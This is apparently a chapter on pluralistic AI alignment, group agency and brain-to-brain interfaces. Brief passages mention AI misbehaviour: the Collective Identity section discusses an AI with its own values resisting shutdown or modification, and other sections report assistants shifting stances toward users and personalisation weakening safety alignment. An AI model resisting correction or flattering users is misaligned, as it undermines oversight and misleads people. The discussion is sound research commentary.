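Most of the methods so far turn many people's contributions into a single score, constitution or default. Developers can also try to keep the disagreement by designing AI to represent several value systems, an approach researchers call pluralistic alignment.

### One question, three kinds of answer

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralistic alignment. An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A steerable model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone chooses for it, such as that of a religion or a school of philosophy. A distributional model gives each answer as often as the members of a given population would.

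Suppose people ask an assistant whether assisted dying should be legal. The last row of the table uses the shares from the 2026 Ipsos poll.

| Form | What the assistant does | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives everyone the main arguments for and against, and the case for improving end-of-life care first | No reasonable view is missing |
| Steerable | Argues against legalisation for Carla, who asked for the view of a campaigner worried about pressure on frail patients | The answer is faithful to that view |
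| Distributional | Answers "yes" to about 68 people in every 100, "no" to 16, and takes no side with 16 | The shares match the poll |

The Overton answer is the most useful to someone who is still deciding. A steered answer helps someone writing a speech or trying to understand an opponent. Distributional pluralism is a strange way to give advice, because the answer a user gets depends on chance, but it suits a researcher who wants to test a survey on a model before paying real respondents.

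Developers have produced Overton answers by combining several models, each representing a different community, with another model that summarises their responses. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to produce these answers on its own. With either method, someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. If too many answers count as reasonable, the model may present a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could also indicate how much support each answer has.

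The usual training seems to work against the distributional form. A model that has only learned to predict text tends to give answers about as often as they occur in that text. Sorensen and colleagues compared such models with versions trained further as assistants, checking how closely each matched people's answers to surveys from the United States, Japan and Germany and to a personality questionnaire. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the assistant version was further from the human answers. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance from American answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 means identical distributions. The models are old, but the result is consistent with how RLHF can turn a modest majority into near unanimity.

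### Training a model to match a population

Jo (2026) tried to reverse this narrowing in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*. The data were 1,506 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked a panel of Americans. One question was what priority the federal government should give to spending more on education. In response, 53.8% called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority, and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% said it should not be done.

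Training on majority labels would treat "a top priority" as the correct answer. Jo used all four shares as the target. The model, a small version of Llama 3.2, gives each option a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities to minimise the cross-entropy,

−Σ P(v) · log Q(v),

where P(v) is the share of people who chose option v, Q(v) is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over all the options and questions. This is lowest when the two distributions are identical. On the education question, a perfect match has a loss of about 1.03. A model that gives "a top priority" 90% of the time and the other options 8%, 1% and 1% has a loss of 1.47, which is worse than the 1.39 it would get by choosing at random. Training therefore penalises a model for being too sure of the majority's answer.

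Jo trained the model on 70% of the questions, used 15% to choose the best version, and kept 15% for the final test. Jo evaluated it using Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Moving some probability from "a top priority" to "should not be done" adds three times as much to the distance as moving it to the neighbouring option.

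| Method | Average distance from the public's answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Trained model, training questions | 0.12 |
| Trained model, unseen questions | 0.13 |

Temperature is a setting that spreads out or concentrates a model's probabilities without changing their order. Finding the best temperature for each question requires the public's answers to that question, so this method can't be used on questions the public hasn't answered. The trained model did nearly as well on questions it had never seen, removing about two fifths of the original error.

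Because Jo split the questions at random, the unseen ones covered the same subjects as the training ones. In a harder test, Jo trained the model on one subject and tested it on others, and its answers moved closer to the public's in nearly every case. Training on politics or COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions. This suggests a developer may not need a poll on every issue, at least where opinions on different issues are correlated.

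The training also lowered the model's scores on a test of general knowledge in most of the subjects Jo examined. In a separate experiment, Jo trained the model on the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess the most common answers to questions such as what people read besides books. Its knowledge scores rose, but it cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines. A larger model might do better, but Jo did not test one.

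Matching the public as a whole can also hide serious mistakes about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80% prefer option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly predicts 50% overall, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Checking smaller groups would reveal this error, but the estimates become less reliable because each group has fewer respondents.

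### Answers for one person

Personalisation means fitting a model to a single user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes it as a kind of steering. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a separate aim, because a model can predict what Carla wants without representing how she and Ewa disagree. One method is a personalised reward model, which scores answers for a particular user, so the same answer can score high for Carla and low for Ewa.

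In *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025), Dong, Hu and colleagues compared eight personalisation methods on three preference datasets. When users disagreed strongly, the methods' performance differed by up to 36%, so the choice of method matters most for the people whom an average serves worst. They also found that personalisation could worsen a model's safety alignment by up to 20%, so training a model to suit one person may remove some of the caution it learned from everyone else.

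A model can match someone's answers without having adopted their values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of models that make decisions for organisations, found that in one field, models with about the same accuracy could differ greatly in how closely they followed the organisation's own way of deciding. A hospice's assistant could likewise decide ordinary cases correctly for the wrong reasons, and then get an unusual case wrong.

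It is also unclear whether models hold any moral perspective steadily. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, put nine leading models into three simulated jobs. In one, a model that monitors a chemical plant detects a leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario with the same morally relevant facts and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of severity. Rewording alone changed how often a model chose an action by up to 99 percentage points, and no model was consistent across all three jobs. Libert and colleagues go too far in concluding that such agents are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned, because they chose dilemmas in which both options were defensible, where small differences in wording are most likely to change the decision. Still, a user who steers a model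 towards a perspective should not assume that the model will keep to it.

Whether personalisation protects individuality depends partly on what information the model has about the person. Suppose 60% of Catholic nurses oppose assisted dying, and a model's only information about Dev is that he is a Catholic nurse. If it assigns the majority view to everyone in that group, it will be wrong about 40% of them. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can stereotype people in this way. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) proposes that models represent roles instead of types of people. A clinician, an administrator and a patient advocate have different duties, evidence and authority, and a model can reason from those without inferring anyone's religion. This reduces stereotyping, but it doesn't reveal what Dev himself thinks.

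A model that learns from Dev's own choices avoids the stereotype but may isolate him. In the 2026 audit of political alignment, assistants' stance on abortion moved towards the user's. If the same happens with assisted dying, Carla and Ewa will each hear their own side and may find the other's position harder to understand. The population would still hold varied views, but each person would see fewer of them. An Overton answer shows everyone several views, but everyone may see the same few arguments in the same words. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to personalise tone and level of detail automatically, but take a side only when the user asks it to.

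### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose abandoning combined preferences as the target. Each AI system would instead follow standards that suit its social role and that people with different values negotiate and accept. Carla and Ewa could agree on what makes a good hospice nurse even if they disagree about assisted dying, and they might also agree on what makes a good AI assistant.

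In their view, RLHF already works partly like this, because raters usually judge which answer is more helpful or truthful, not which one they would enjoy. The difference can change the result. Most users might enjoy an assistant that reproduces copyrighted stories, so adding up their preferences would favour one. But if people negotiate a standard for assistants, they may accept a veto for copyright holders.

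Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a general-purpose AI assistant on the ideal of a good human assistant. Such an assistant stays uncertain about what the user wants and does not assume that a preference in one situation carries over to another. It recognises that some choices have no clearly best option. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people, so it may refuse to help harm them. If a patient were torn between asking for help to die and staying longer with her family, the assistant would explain the options and leave the decision to her.

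Developers could meet these standards more easily than they could maximise humanity's combined preferences. They would not have to infer and compare the preferences of billions of people, and companies would not have to be impartially benevolent, an expectation Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider unrealistic. Each party only needs to gain more from cooperating than from refusing.

People may still fail to agree. If a system affects hardly anyone except its user, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see little harm in each side having its own system. If it seriously harms others, they hope people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. They would also accept standards that people would hypothetically agree to, which requires much less negotiation, but someone has to predict an agreement that nobody has made, as in CEV. Role standards help least when one decision applies to everyone, such as whether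 to keep a hospice open, because people can agree that an AI should be honest and careful and still disagree about what it should decide.

### The case for a floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that many common values do not deserve representation. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A model that followed local opinion would recommend physical punishment wherever most parents approve of it. Their other examples include wife-beating, caste segregation and corruption. Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. For instance, 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, but people can believe this and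 still strongly disapprove of it.

Kazeev and Phan would hold every AI to the same minimum requirements, which they call a floor and place above extrapolated wishes. Competence is the goal, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how the AI may pursue it. Above the floor, they favour a good deal of pluralism. An AI should adapt to local language and customs, and present the range of reasonable views on questions where no external evidence makes one side clearly right, which probably include assisted dying.

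Pluralists can reply that they never proposed to represent everything. Sorensen and colleagues allow top-down restrictions on which answers count as reasonable, and would consider ruling out steering towards hate speech. Ratto and colleagues also say that pluralistic systems need limits based on safety and rights. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that leading pluralists accept limits, so the disagreement is mostly about priority. Kazeev and Phan want developers to set the limits openly at the start and then fit representation within them.

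Their floor may not exclude everything they want it to. Accuracy requires an AI to tell parents about the evidence that beating harms children. But a wish to live apart from another caste is not a factual error, and an AI could help someone act on it without lying. Lawfulness may even make things worse, since by their count 67 countries criminalise same-sex activity. They reply that they mean predictable and evenly applied rules, and that unjust laws are a separate problem, but a cruel law can be predictable too. To rule out such cases, they would need a principle about what people owe one another, which they could not defend by external measurement.

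### Who draws the line

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a developer could poll people on which answers are reasonable and set a minimum level of support. With the answers to the education question as a rough guide, a 5% threshold would exclude the view that the government should not increase spending, which had 3.9% support, equivalent to about ten million American adults. A 3% threshold would include it. No threshold can exclude a cruel view that is popular, and a view that passes in one country may fail in another. Ratto and colleagues ask whether the relevant population is a system's users worldwide, a local community, experts or marginalized people. They regard the choice as a policy decision that statistics cannot settle.

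*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) therefore treats alignment as a problem of governance. LaCroix thinks we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what downsides. His example is predictive policing, where the communities most affected by the software have the least power to correct it. Kazeev and Phan would publish each version of the floor with reasons and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. This would be better than companies deciding privately, but a challenge has little force unless someone outside the company can require a change.

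### Do models all give the same answers?

Models may lose variety by accident, in addition to the views that limits remove on purpose. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Artificial Hivemind*. They use "hivemind" to mean a set of models with similar outputs, and do not claim that the models form an agent. They tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations with a chatbot, and reported 25 of the models in detail. They collected 50 responses to each request from each model and compared the responses' embeddings, with higher scores for closer meanings.

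Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth. If this similarity extends to contested questions, a user who switches assistants for a second opinion may get much the same answer.

The training signal may be part of the cause. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of responses, from 25 people per example. Reward models matched people's ratings less well when the raters' tastes differed, even if the responses were of similar overall quality. Training on reward models' scores could easily favour one style among several that people like equally.

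But a similarity of 0.8 means little without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues compare it with the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither team measured how similar people's answers would be.

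The two teams also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for metaphors about time and found two main groups of answers, one calling time a river and the other a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 such metaphors from 15 newer models and found that 80.5% mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, along with many rarer images. They also checked responses from 43 models that Jiang's team had shared, and 90.2% of those responses mentioned a river and only 3.3% weaving. Both results count against the description of two main groups, but answers dominated by one metaphor are hardly more varied. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer's team tried, so the example probably exaggerates how similar models' answers are in general.

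Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more varied. Jiang and colleagues see such methods as part of the solution, but they want training to preserve variety by default, because otherwise users have to know to ask for it.

### Do people become more alike?

Similar outputs matter more if they make people's own work and opinions more similar. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had nearly 300 people write very short stories. Some worked alone, while others could get either one idea or up to five from a language model. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative on average, and less creative writers gained the most. Each writer therefore had a reason to use the model, even though its ideas made the group's stories more alike.

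Ashkinaze and colleagues found the opposite effect on variety in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2025). More than 800 people from over 40 countries looked at example ideas and then thought of their own, which became examples for later participants. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, people's ideas were individually no more creative but more varied as a group. The results may differ because Doshi and Hauser's writers received an idea they could build a whole story on, whereas Ashkinaze's participants saw examples and then had to come up with something else.

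Both experiments used short creative tasks, which are very different from years of moral and political advice. The morally programmed assistants had at most small effects on people's views about euthanasia. Small effects could still add up if millions of people consult models that give similar advice, and they would be more likely to cancel out if the models' advice varied as much as people's views do.

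## Groups that think and act as one

People who pick up the same opinions from the same AI assistant become more alike, but they do not become an agent. They make no joint decisions that others could ask about or hold them to. Three people on a hospital's ethics panel may agree on far less and still form an agent, because they have a way of reaching decisions together and acting on them.

### What makes a group an agent

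List and Pettit argue in *Group agency* (2011) that group agents really exist, over and above the people who compose them. Their examples include companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out their three conditions for being an agent: having beliefs or other states that represent how things are, having desires or preferences, and being able to process both and act on them. Something can meet these conditions without having a brain or any experiences.

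A group meets the conditions for agency through organisation. *Collective Wisdom*, an essay on how groups form judgements, contrasts expert panels and courts with a random crowd of pedestrians, which has no voting procedure or other way to issue a joint statement. So the members of a group agent need only talk, write and vote. A brain-to-brain interface might let them exchange judgements faster, but they would still need a procedure for combining them. In Danaher and Petersen's terms, a group agent needs rational unity but not phenomenological unity.

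### Three consistent members, one inconsistent panel

Suppose assisted dying is legal, and a panel of Carla, Dev and Ewa must approve a patient's request if she is terminally ill and her choice is free from pressure, and refuse it otherwise. All three apply this law, whatever they think of it.

| | Terminally ill? | Free from pressure? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | Yes | No | No |
| Dev | No | Yes | No |
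| Ewa | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. The panel finds that the patient meets both conditions, yet it refuses her request. Carla and Ewa form the majority on illness, Dev and Ewa the majority on pressure, and only Ewa belongs to both.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where three judges may have to decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and so whether the defendant is liable. A group can also run into the problem over several votes. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it votes on whether to cut other spending, and the majority's answer may not fit what the party has already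 announced.

### List and Pettit's theorem

Majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. List and Pettit assume that each member's judgements are complete, consistent and deductively closed. In other words, the member accepts each statement or its opposite, never accepts both, and accepts whatever follows from the rest. They then set three conditions for a rule that turns the members' judgements into the group's:

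- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such judgements.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a statement depends only on which members accept that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

They proved that no rule meeting these conditions always produces group judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Arrow's theorem is closely related, but it applies to rankings of options rather than yes-or-no judgements on connected questions.

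The proof for the panel starts from three statements that have two supporters each: "she is terminally ill", "her choice is free from pressure" and "she does not meet both conditions". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the panel must accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must accept by completeness that she meets both conditions, and therefore that she is terminally ill, which it did not accept. Adding pairs of members with opposite views extends the proof to any larger odd number. With an even number of members, an evenly split vote is enough to cause the failure.

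### What a group can give up

A group that wants to be consistent has to relax one of the conditions. Universal domain is the one to relax if discussion brings the members' views closer together. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. Majority voting then gives the group the views of the person in the middle. But Carla, Dev and Ewa cannot form such a line, and further discussion is not guaranteed to help.

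The group could give up anonymity by letting a chair decide whenever the majority's judgements conflict, perhaps with a right of appeal. List and Pettit think company directors often have this role. Or the group could give up completeness and accept only statements with very broad support. If there are three questions and each accepted answer needs more than two thirds of the votes, fewer than a third of the members reject each one. At least one member therefore accepts them all, so they must be consistent. On a panel of three, however, more than two thirds means everyone, so Carla, Dev and Ewa would decide nothing and the patient would have to wait.

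### Deciding by premises or by conclusion

Relaxing systematicity is often more practical. If the panel votes on the two conditions, the premises, and lets the law determine the conclusion, it approves the request. If the members vote only on the conclusion, the panel refuses the request.

Voting on premises gives the panel reasons it can explain to the patient and apply to the next case. When the panel votes only on the conclusion, it cannot tell her which condition she failed, because for each condition, most members think she met it. But someone has to choose the premises, and List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. A member who is sure the request should fail could start from the refusal and ask the panel to reconsider whether she is free from pressure.

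Voting on premises also gives members a reason to lie. Carla opposes the request but thinks the patient is terminally ill. If she votes that the patient is not, the panel reaches that finding by two votes to one and refuses the request. When the panel votes only on the conclusion, she gains nothing by misreporting her view.

Neither method is more accurate in every case. Suppose each member is right about each condition 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A patient who meets both conditions then has a 61% chance of approval if the panel votes on the premises and a 49% chance if it votes on the conclusion. For a patient who meets only one condition, the chances are 17% and 11%. So the choice depends partly on whether wrongly refusing a patient is worse than wrongly approving one, and the panel's members are unlikely to agree about that.

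### A view that no member holds

By voting on the premises, the panel concludes that the request should succeed, although two of its three members disagree. A group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. List and Pettit describe three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the protection works and the loss of pay is bearable. The first worker doubts that the protection works, the second doubts that the danger is serious, and the third cannot bear the loss. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so the company gives up the pay rise even though all three workers oppose doing so.

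This is a problem for the idea that a collective mind simply expresses its members. In *group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit argue that a rational group's view on one question generally has to depend on what its members think about many questions. Suppose Dev comes to agree with Carla that the patient is terminally ill but under pressure. The vote on the request is still two to one against, but the panel now finds that she fails a condition, so it refuses. Counting the members' views on the request therefore does not reveal the panel's view.

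A group can be an agent without anything mysterious being added to its members, and List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, describes the foundations of group agency as "individualistic". *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) goes further and argues that List and Pettit's main argument is invalid. On this view, cases like the panel's do not show that facts about groups are hard to reduce to facts about their members, or impossible to predict from them. That seems right for the panel, since anyone with the full table and the rule can work out its decision in seconds. But most members may still reject a fully predictable decision.

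The same can happen with an AI that takes its principles from the public. The Americans in Anthropic's experiment voted on each principle separately. Popular principles could together imply an answer that most of those voters would reject, and a model that reasoned correctly from the principles would give that answer.

### Do such groups have minds?

The philosopher Bryce Huebner sets a higher standard in his book *Macrocognition*. He accepts that we can often predict what a group will do by treating it as a rational agent, but he does not think this shows that the group has a mind. According to Tollefsen's review of the book, Huebner excludes organisations that only carry out the aims of a few powerful people, because everyone else is then a tool. He also excludes behaviour that arises when individuals follow simple rules, as when termites build a nest.

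Huebner's third principle excludes groups that do nothing more sophisticated than their members do. After the Challenger space shuttle exploded, shares in the contractor Morton Thiokol kept falling while those of three other contractors stabilised. The writer James Surowiecki took this as the stock market's judgement that Thiokol was responsible. Huebner replies that the individual traders' judgements explain the fall. Blomberg, in another review of *Macrocognition*, points out that the principle also excludes List and Pettit's groups, since any judge can vote on premises and draw a conclusion. It excludes Carla's panel for the same reason.

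Huebner thinks a group needs specialised parts to have a mind, and that these parts must solve different problems and combine their results, much as the parts of a brain do. One of his examples is a US Navy navigation team, in which two people measure the directions of landmarks, a third records the measurements, and a fourth draws lines on a chart to find the ship's position. A sceptic will say that the person with the chart knows where the ship is and the team does not. Blomberg accepts that the team processes information as a system, but only in the sense that a honeybee colony does.

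Huebner expects few groups to meet his criteria fully. He suggests that large physics collaborations may come close, but he doubts that they can take responsibility for what they claim to know, because no single member understands the whole project. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* is more sceptical and argues that examples of shared problem-solving establish nothing substantive about group-level thinking. Huebner has a fair reply to the objection that members' minds make a group mind superfluous. By the same reasoning, the workings of a person's brain would make that person's mind superfluous.

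Blomberg doubts that a company needs a brain-like structure to be responsible for its actions, and this seems right. The panel can owe the patient an explanation even if it has no mind. But if the panel cannot feel anything, it has no well-being to weigh against Carla's, and the fact that it is an agent is no reason to sacrifice her for it.

### An AI without a separate identity

*Collective Identity*, by a team from the research programme AI Safety Camp, proposes building a group agent out of a person and an AI. The team wants the AI to be corrigible, meaning that it does not resist when people shut it down or change it. An AI with its own values may resist if those values differ from its user's, so the team would train the AI to have no separate identity or values and to regard itself as part of a larger whole.

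The post begins with a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his troop. On one account, he is an altruist who values his comrades' lives and reasons that he must die to protect them. On the other, he identifies with the troop, so the troop's concern for its own survival explains what he does, even though one brain makes the decision. A clever argument might persuade the altruist that he need not die, but the soldier who identifies with the troop does not look for a way out. The team thinks most alignment research tries to build AI that resembles the altruist, and it wants to try building AI that resembles the soldier who identifies with his troop.

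The team's method depends on the AI's model of itself. A system that learns to predict text and also sees its own output needs some way to predict its own behaviour. The data and the training process influence this self-model, which could represent the person and the AI as parts of one system, with the AI extending what the person can do. This would not require the AI to believe it is human. The team cites people with several identities, and patients who still act as one person after surgeons cut the connection between the halves of their brains. These cases suggest that one brain need not mean one identity, but they are weak evidence that developers could produce a particular identity on purpose.

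The team admits it has no clear training plan. It offers chat assistants as an example of what to avoid, because their training includes many conversations in which the assistant refuses a request. A model that learns from these may come to treat the assistant as a separate agent with its own preferences. A commenter suggests having a person and a language model take turns writing something, such as a strategy for a new company, and rewarding them for the joint result. A simulated person would usually take the human's place to save money.

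This might produce good teamwork, but two separate agents who both wanted the reward could do just as well, so the result would not show whether the AI identified with the person or was only cooperating. The team says that how to tell collective identity apart from altruism and imitation is an open question. The same commenter warns that collective behaviour is poor evidence of a collective self-model, because an ant colony acts as one although the ants probably have no model of the colony.

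Refusals also protect people outside the partnership. If a man wants help hurting Steve, an AI with no values of its own has no reason to object. The post says people come closest to giving up their own values in armies, cults and clans, which are not reassuring models. One commenter adds corporations, where employees often pursue profit through work they think is slightly unethical. Another argues that a healthy collective identity does not overwrite the individual's.

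### Whose aims would the whole follow?

The main objection in the comments is that the plan would work only if alignment meant matching one person with one AI. The critic argues that people's aims conflict so badly that giving everyone greater powers to act and reason would be disastrous. One team member replies that stopping an AI from killing people against its users' wishes is a different problem from stopping users who want to kill. Another says the team started with one person and one AI because that case seemed easier. Both replies are reasonable for a first step, but neither addresses the case in which a shared identity would have to include people who disagree.

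Suppose an AI identifies with the ethics panel and has to send the patient its decision. If the AI follows the panel's votes on the premises, it approves her request. If it follows the vote on the conclusion, it refuses. Loyalty to the panel does not help it choose between them. The soldier with the grenade had an easier task, because everyone in his troop presumably wanted to survive.

If the AI chooses the procedure itself, it has the power that List and Pettit would give to a chair. It needs its own standard for using that power, so it would no longer be just an extension of the members. The members could avoid this by agreeing on a procedure beforehand, including what happens when one of them objects. If they do not, and the AI obeys whoever controls it, then by Huebner's first principle the whole is that person's tool, and the other members have no share in its aims.

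## How human brains could be linked

An ethics panel can become a group agent by talking and voting, but Ana could not feel the pain in Ben's wrist just by talking with him. They would need a brain-to-brain interface, a device that reads signals from one brain and delivers them to another. Researchers have tested simple versions on people since 2013. Participants have used them to play computer games and send two short words, but not to share a pain or a thought.

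### From one brain to another

Rao, Stocco and colleagues (2014), in *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans*, linked pairs of people who had to defend a city from rockets in a computer game. The sender could see the rockets but had no way to fire the cannon. The receiver, about a mile away, could fire it by pressing a touchpad but could not see the game. The link worked in these steps:

1. **Recording:** Electrodes on the sender's scalp picked up the brain's electrical activity, a method called electroencephalography (EEG).
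2. **Decoding:** To fire, the sender imagined moving their right hand, which weakens a particular brain rhythm. A computer detected the change.
3. **Transmission:** The computer sent a "fire" command over the internet.
4. **Stimulation:** A coil against the receiver's head gave a brief magnetic pulse that activated the nerve cells controlling the hand. This is transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). The hand jerked up and fell onto the touchpad.

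The command took about two thirds of a second to produce a press, and the internet accounted for only about a hundredth of a second of that.

Most later experiments added a fifth step, interpretation. Researchers aimed the pulse at the visual area at the back of the brain, where a strong enough pulse makes a person see a flash of light. They told the receiver beforehand that a flash meant "yes" and no flash meant "no".

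### What people have sent

Rao's three pairs destroyed 83%, 25% and 38% of the rockets. The first pair also shot down 38% of the friendly planes. The second pair did badly because the sender, despite completing the training, could not produce clear signals during the game. No pair destroyed any rockets when the researchers turned the coil so that the pulse could not move the hand.

Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues (2014), in *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies*, sent the words "hola" and "ciao" from India to France. The sender imagined moving his hands for a 1 and his feet for a 0. Each letter took five bits, so each word took 20. The team sent seven copies of each word, or 140 bits, which took 70 minutes at two bits a minute. About 11% of the bits arrived wrong in the first transmission and 4% in the second, but a majority vote among the copies recovered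 both words. The receivers reported only whether they saw a flash, and because the team had scrambled the bits, the words could be read only after someone deciphered these reports.

In *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind* (Stocco, Prat and colleagues, 2015), five pairs played a guessing game with eight possible objects and three yes-or-no questions. One player chose the questions with a mouse, and the other answered by looking at one of two lights that flashed at different rates. Activity in the brain's visual area follows the flash rate of the light a person attends to, so EEG can be used to identify that light. The pairs identified the object in 72% of games, compared with 18% when the researchers secretly disabled the link and 12.5% expected from guessing.

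In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018) linked people in five groups of three to play a simplified version of Tetris. The receiver in each group had to decide whether to turn a falling block but could not see the gap it had to fill. Two senders could see the gap, and each sent a yes or a no. The receiver then chose by looking at a flashing light, so nobody had to move a hand. The senders saw the result and could send a correction before the block landed. The groups got 81% of the blocks right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

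In 10 of the 16 trials, the computer falsified one sender's answers, and the receivers learned to rely more on the other sender. The BrainNet team says the receivers learned this solely from the signals to their brains, but the receivers also saw after each trial whether they had succeeded. The game also needed an aggregation rule for when the senders disagreed, which was that the receiver decided and the senders only advised.

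Other teams have used different equipment. In *Human-to-human closed-loop control* (Mashat, Li and Zhang, 2017), a sender triggered a movement in a receiver's hand, and that movement triggered electrical stimulation of the sender's arm. Six pairs achieved a response accuracy of 85%. *Non-invasive transmission of sensorimotor information in humans* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2017) replaced the magnetic pulse with focused ultrasound, aimed at the part of the receiver's brain that handles touch in the hand.

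### Bits per minute

One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Errors reduce the information an answer carries, so one with an 11% error rate carries only about half a bit. The table gives estimates of how much information each link carried, based on the reported timings and error rates.

| Experiment | Yes-or-no signals per minute | Bits per minute after errors |
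|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | 3 at most | 0.7 to 2.4 at most |
| Grau and colleagues | 2 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Stocco and colleagues | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| BrainNet | 4.3 at most | 0.8 at most |

The BrainNet figure is the sum of 0.336 bits per signal from the reliable sender and 0.051 from the unreliable one. The team estimates that the small number of trials could distort each value by about 0.045, so the unreliable sender may have contributed almost no information.

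Speech at 150 words a minute, with five letters to a word, would take 3,750 bits a minute in Grau's five-bit code. Letters are partly predictable from the ones before them, so the true figure is lower, but even one bit per letter gives 750 bits a minute. That is about 300 times the best figure in the table, without counting tone of voice. Stocco and colleagues concede that their pairs could presumably have won every game by talking. They see more use for such links when one person cannot speak or the two have no common language.

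Safety rules cause much of the slowness. Rao's team left at least 20 seconds between magnetic pulses, and the BrainNet team left eight. With one pulse every eight seconds, even a perfect decoder could deliver only 7.5 bits a minute. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) predicts that faster wireless networks will help put an "Internet of Brains" into practice, but the network caused very little of the delay in Rao's experiment.

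### Implants that read and implants that write

Electrodes inside the skull can read far more than electrodes on the scalp. *When Two Become One* (Zohny and Savulescu, 2024) cites two systems that turned brain signals into sentences at 62 and 78 words a minute. At five letters a word and one bit a letter, that is 310 and 390 bits a minute, roughly half the rate of speech. The paper also cites a decoder that needs no surgery. It uses brain scans and a language model to reconstruct a story that a person hears or imagines.

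These systems do only half of what Ana and Ben need. If Ben had one, Ana could read his words on a screen, just as she reads his text messages now. Implants that deliver signals also exist. Cochlear implants give deaf people a sense of sound, and deep brain stimulators treat some illnesses, but neither puts another person's thought into the brain. *Direct Communication Between Brains*, a systematic review of brain-to-brain interfaces, found that even the more complex applications transferred only binary information. In May 2026, *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* still used a BrainNet-style system to illustrate linked brains.

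### Rats and monkeys

Experiments on animals can use implants both to read brain activity and to stimulate it. In *A brain-to-brain interface for real-time sharing of sensorimotor information* (2013), the neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis's group linked pairs of rats. In one task, a light showed the first rat which of two levers would bring a reward. Electrodes sent signals from its brain to the matching area of the second rat's brain, and the second rat had to choose a lever without seeing the light. According to *When “I” becomes “We”*, the second rat did no better than chance without the link but significantly better with it. The first rat got an extra reward when the second chose correctly, so it had an incentive to produce clear signals. The link also worked between a rat in North Carolina and one in Brazil.

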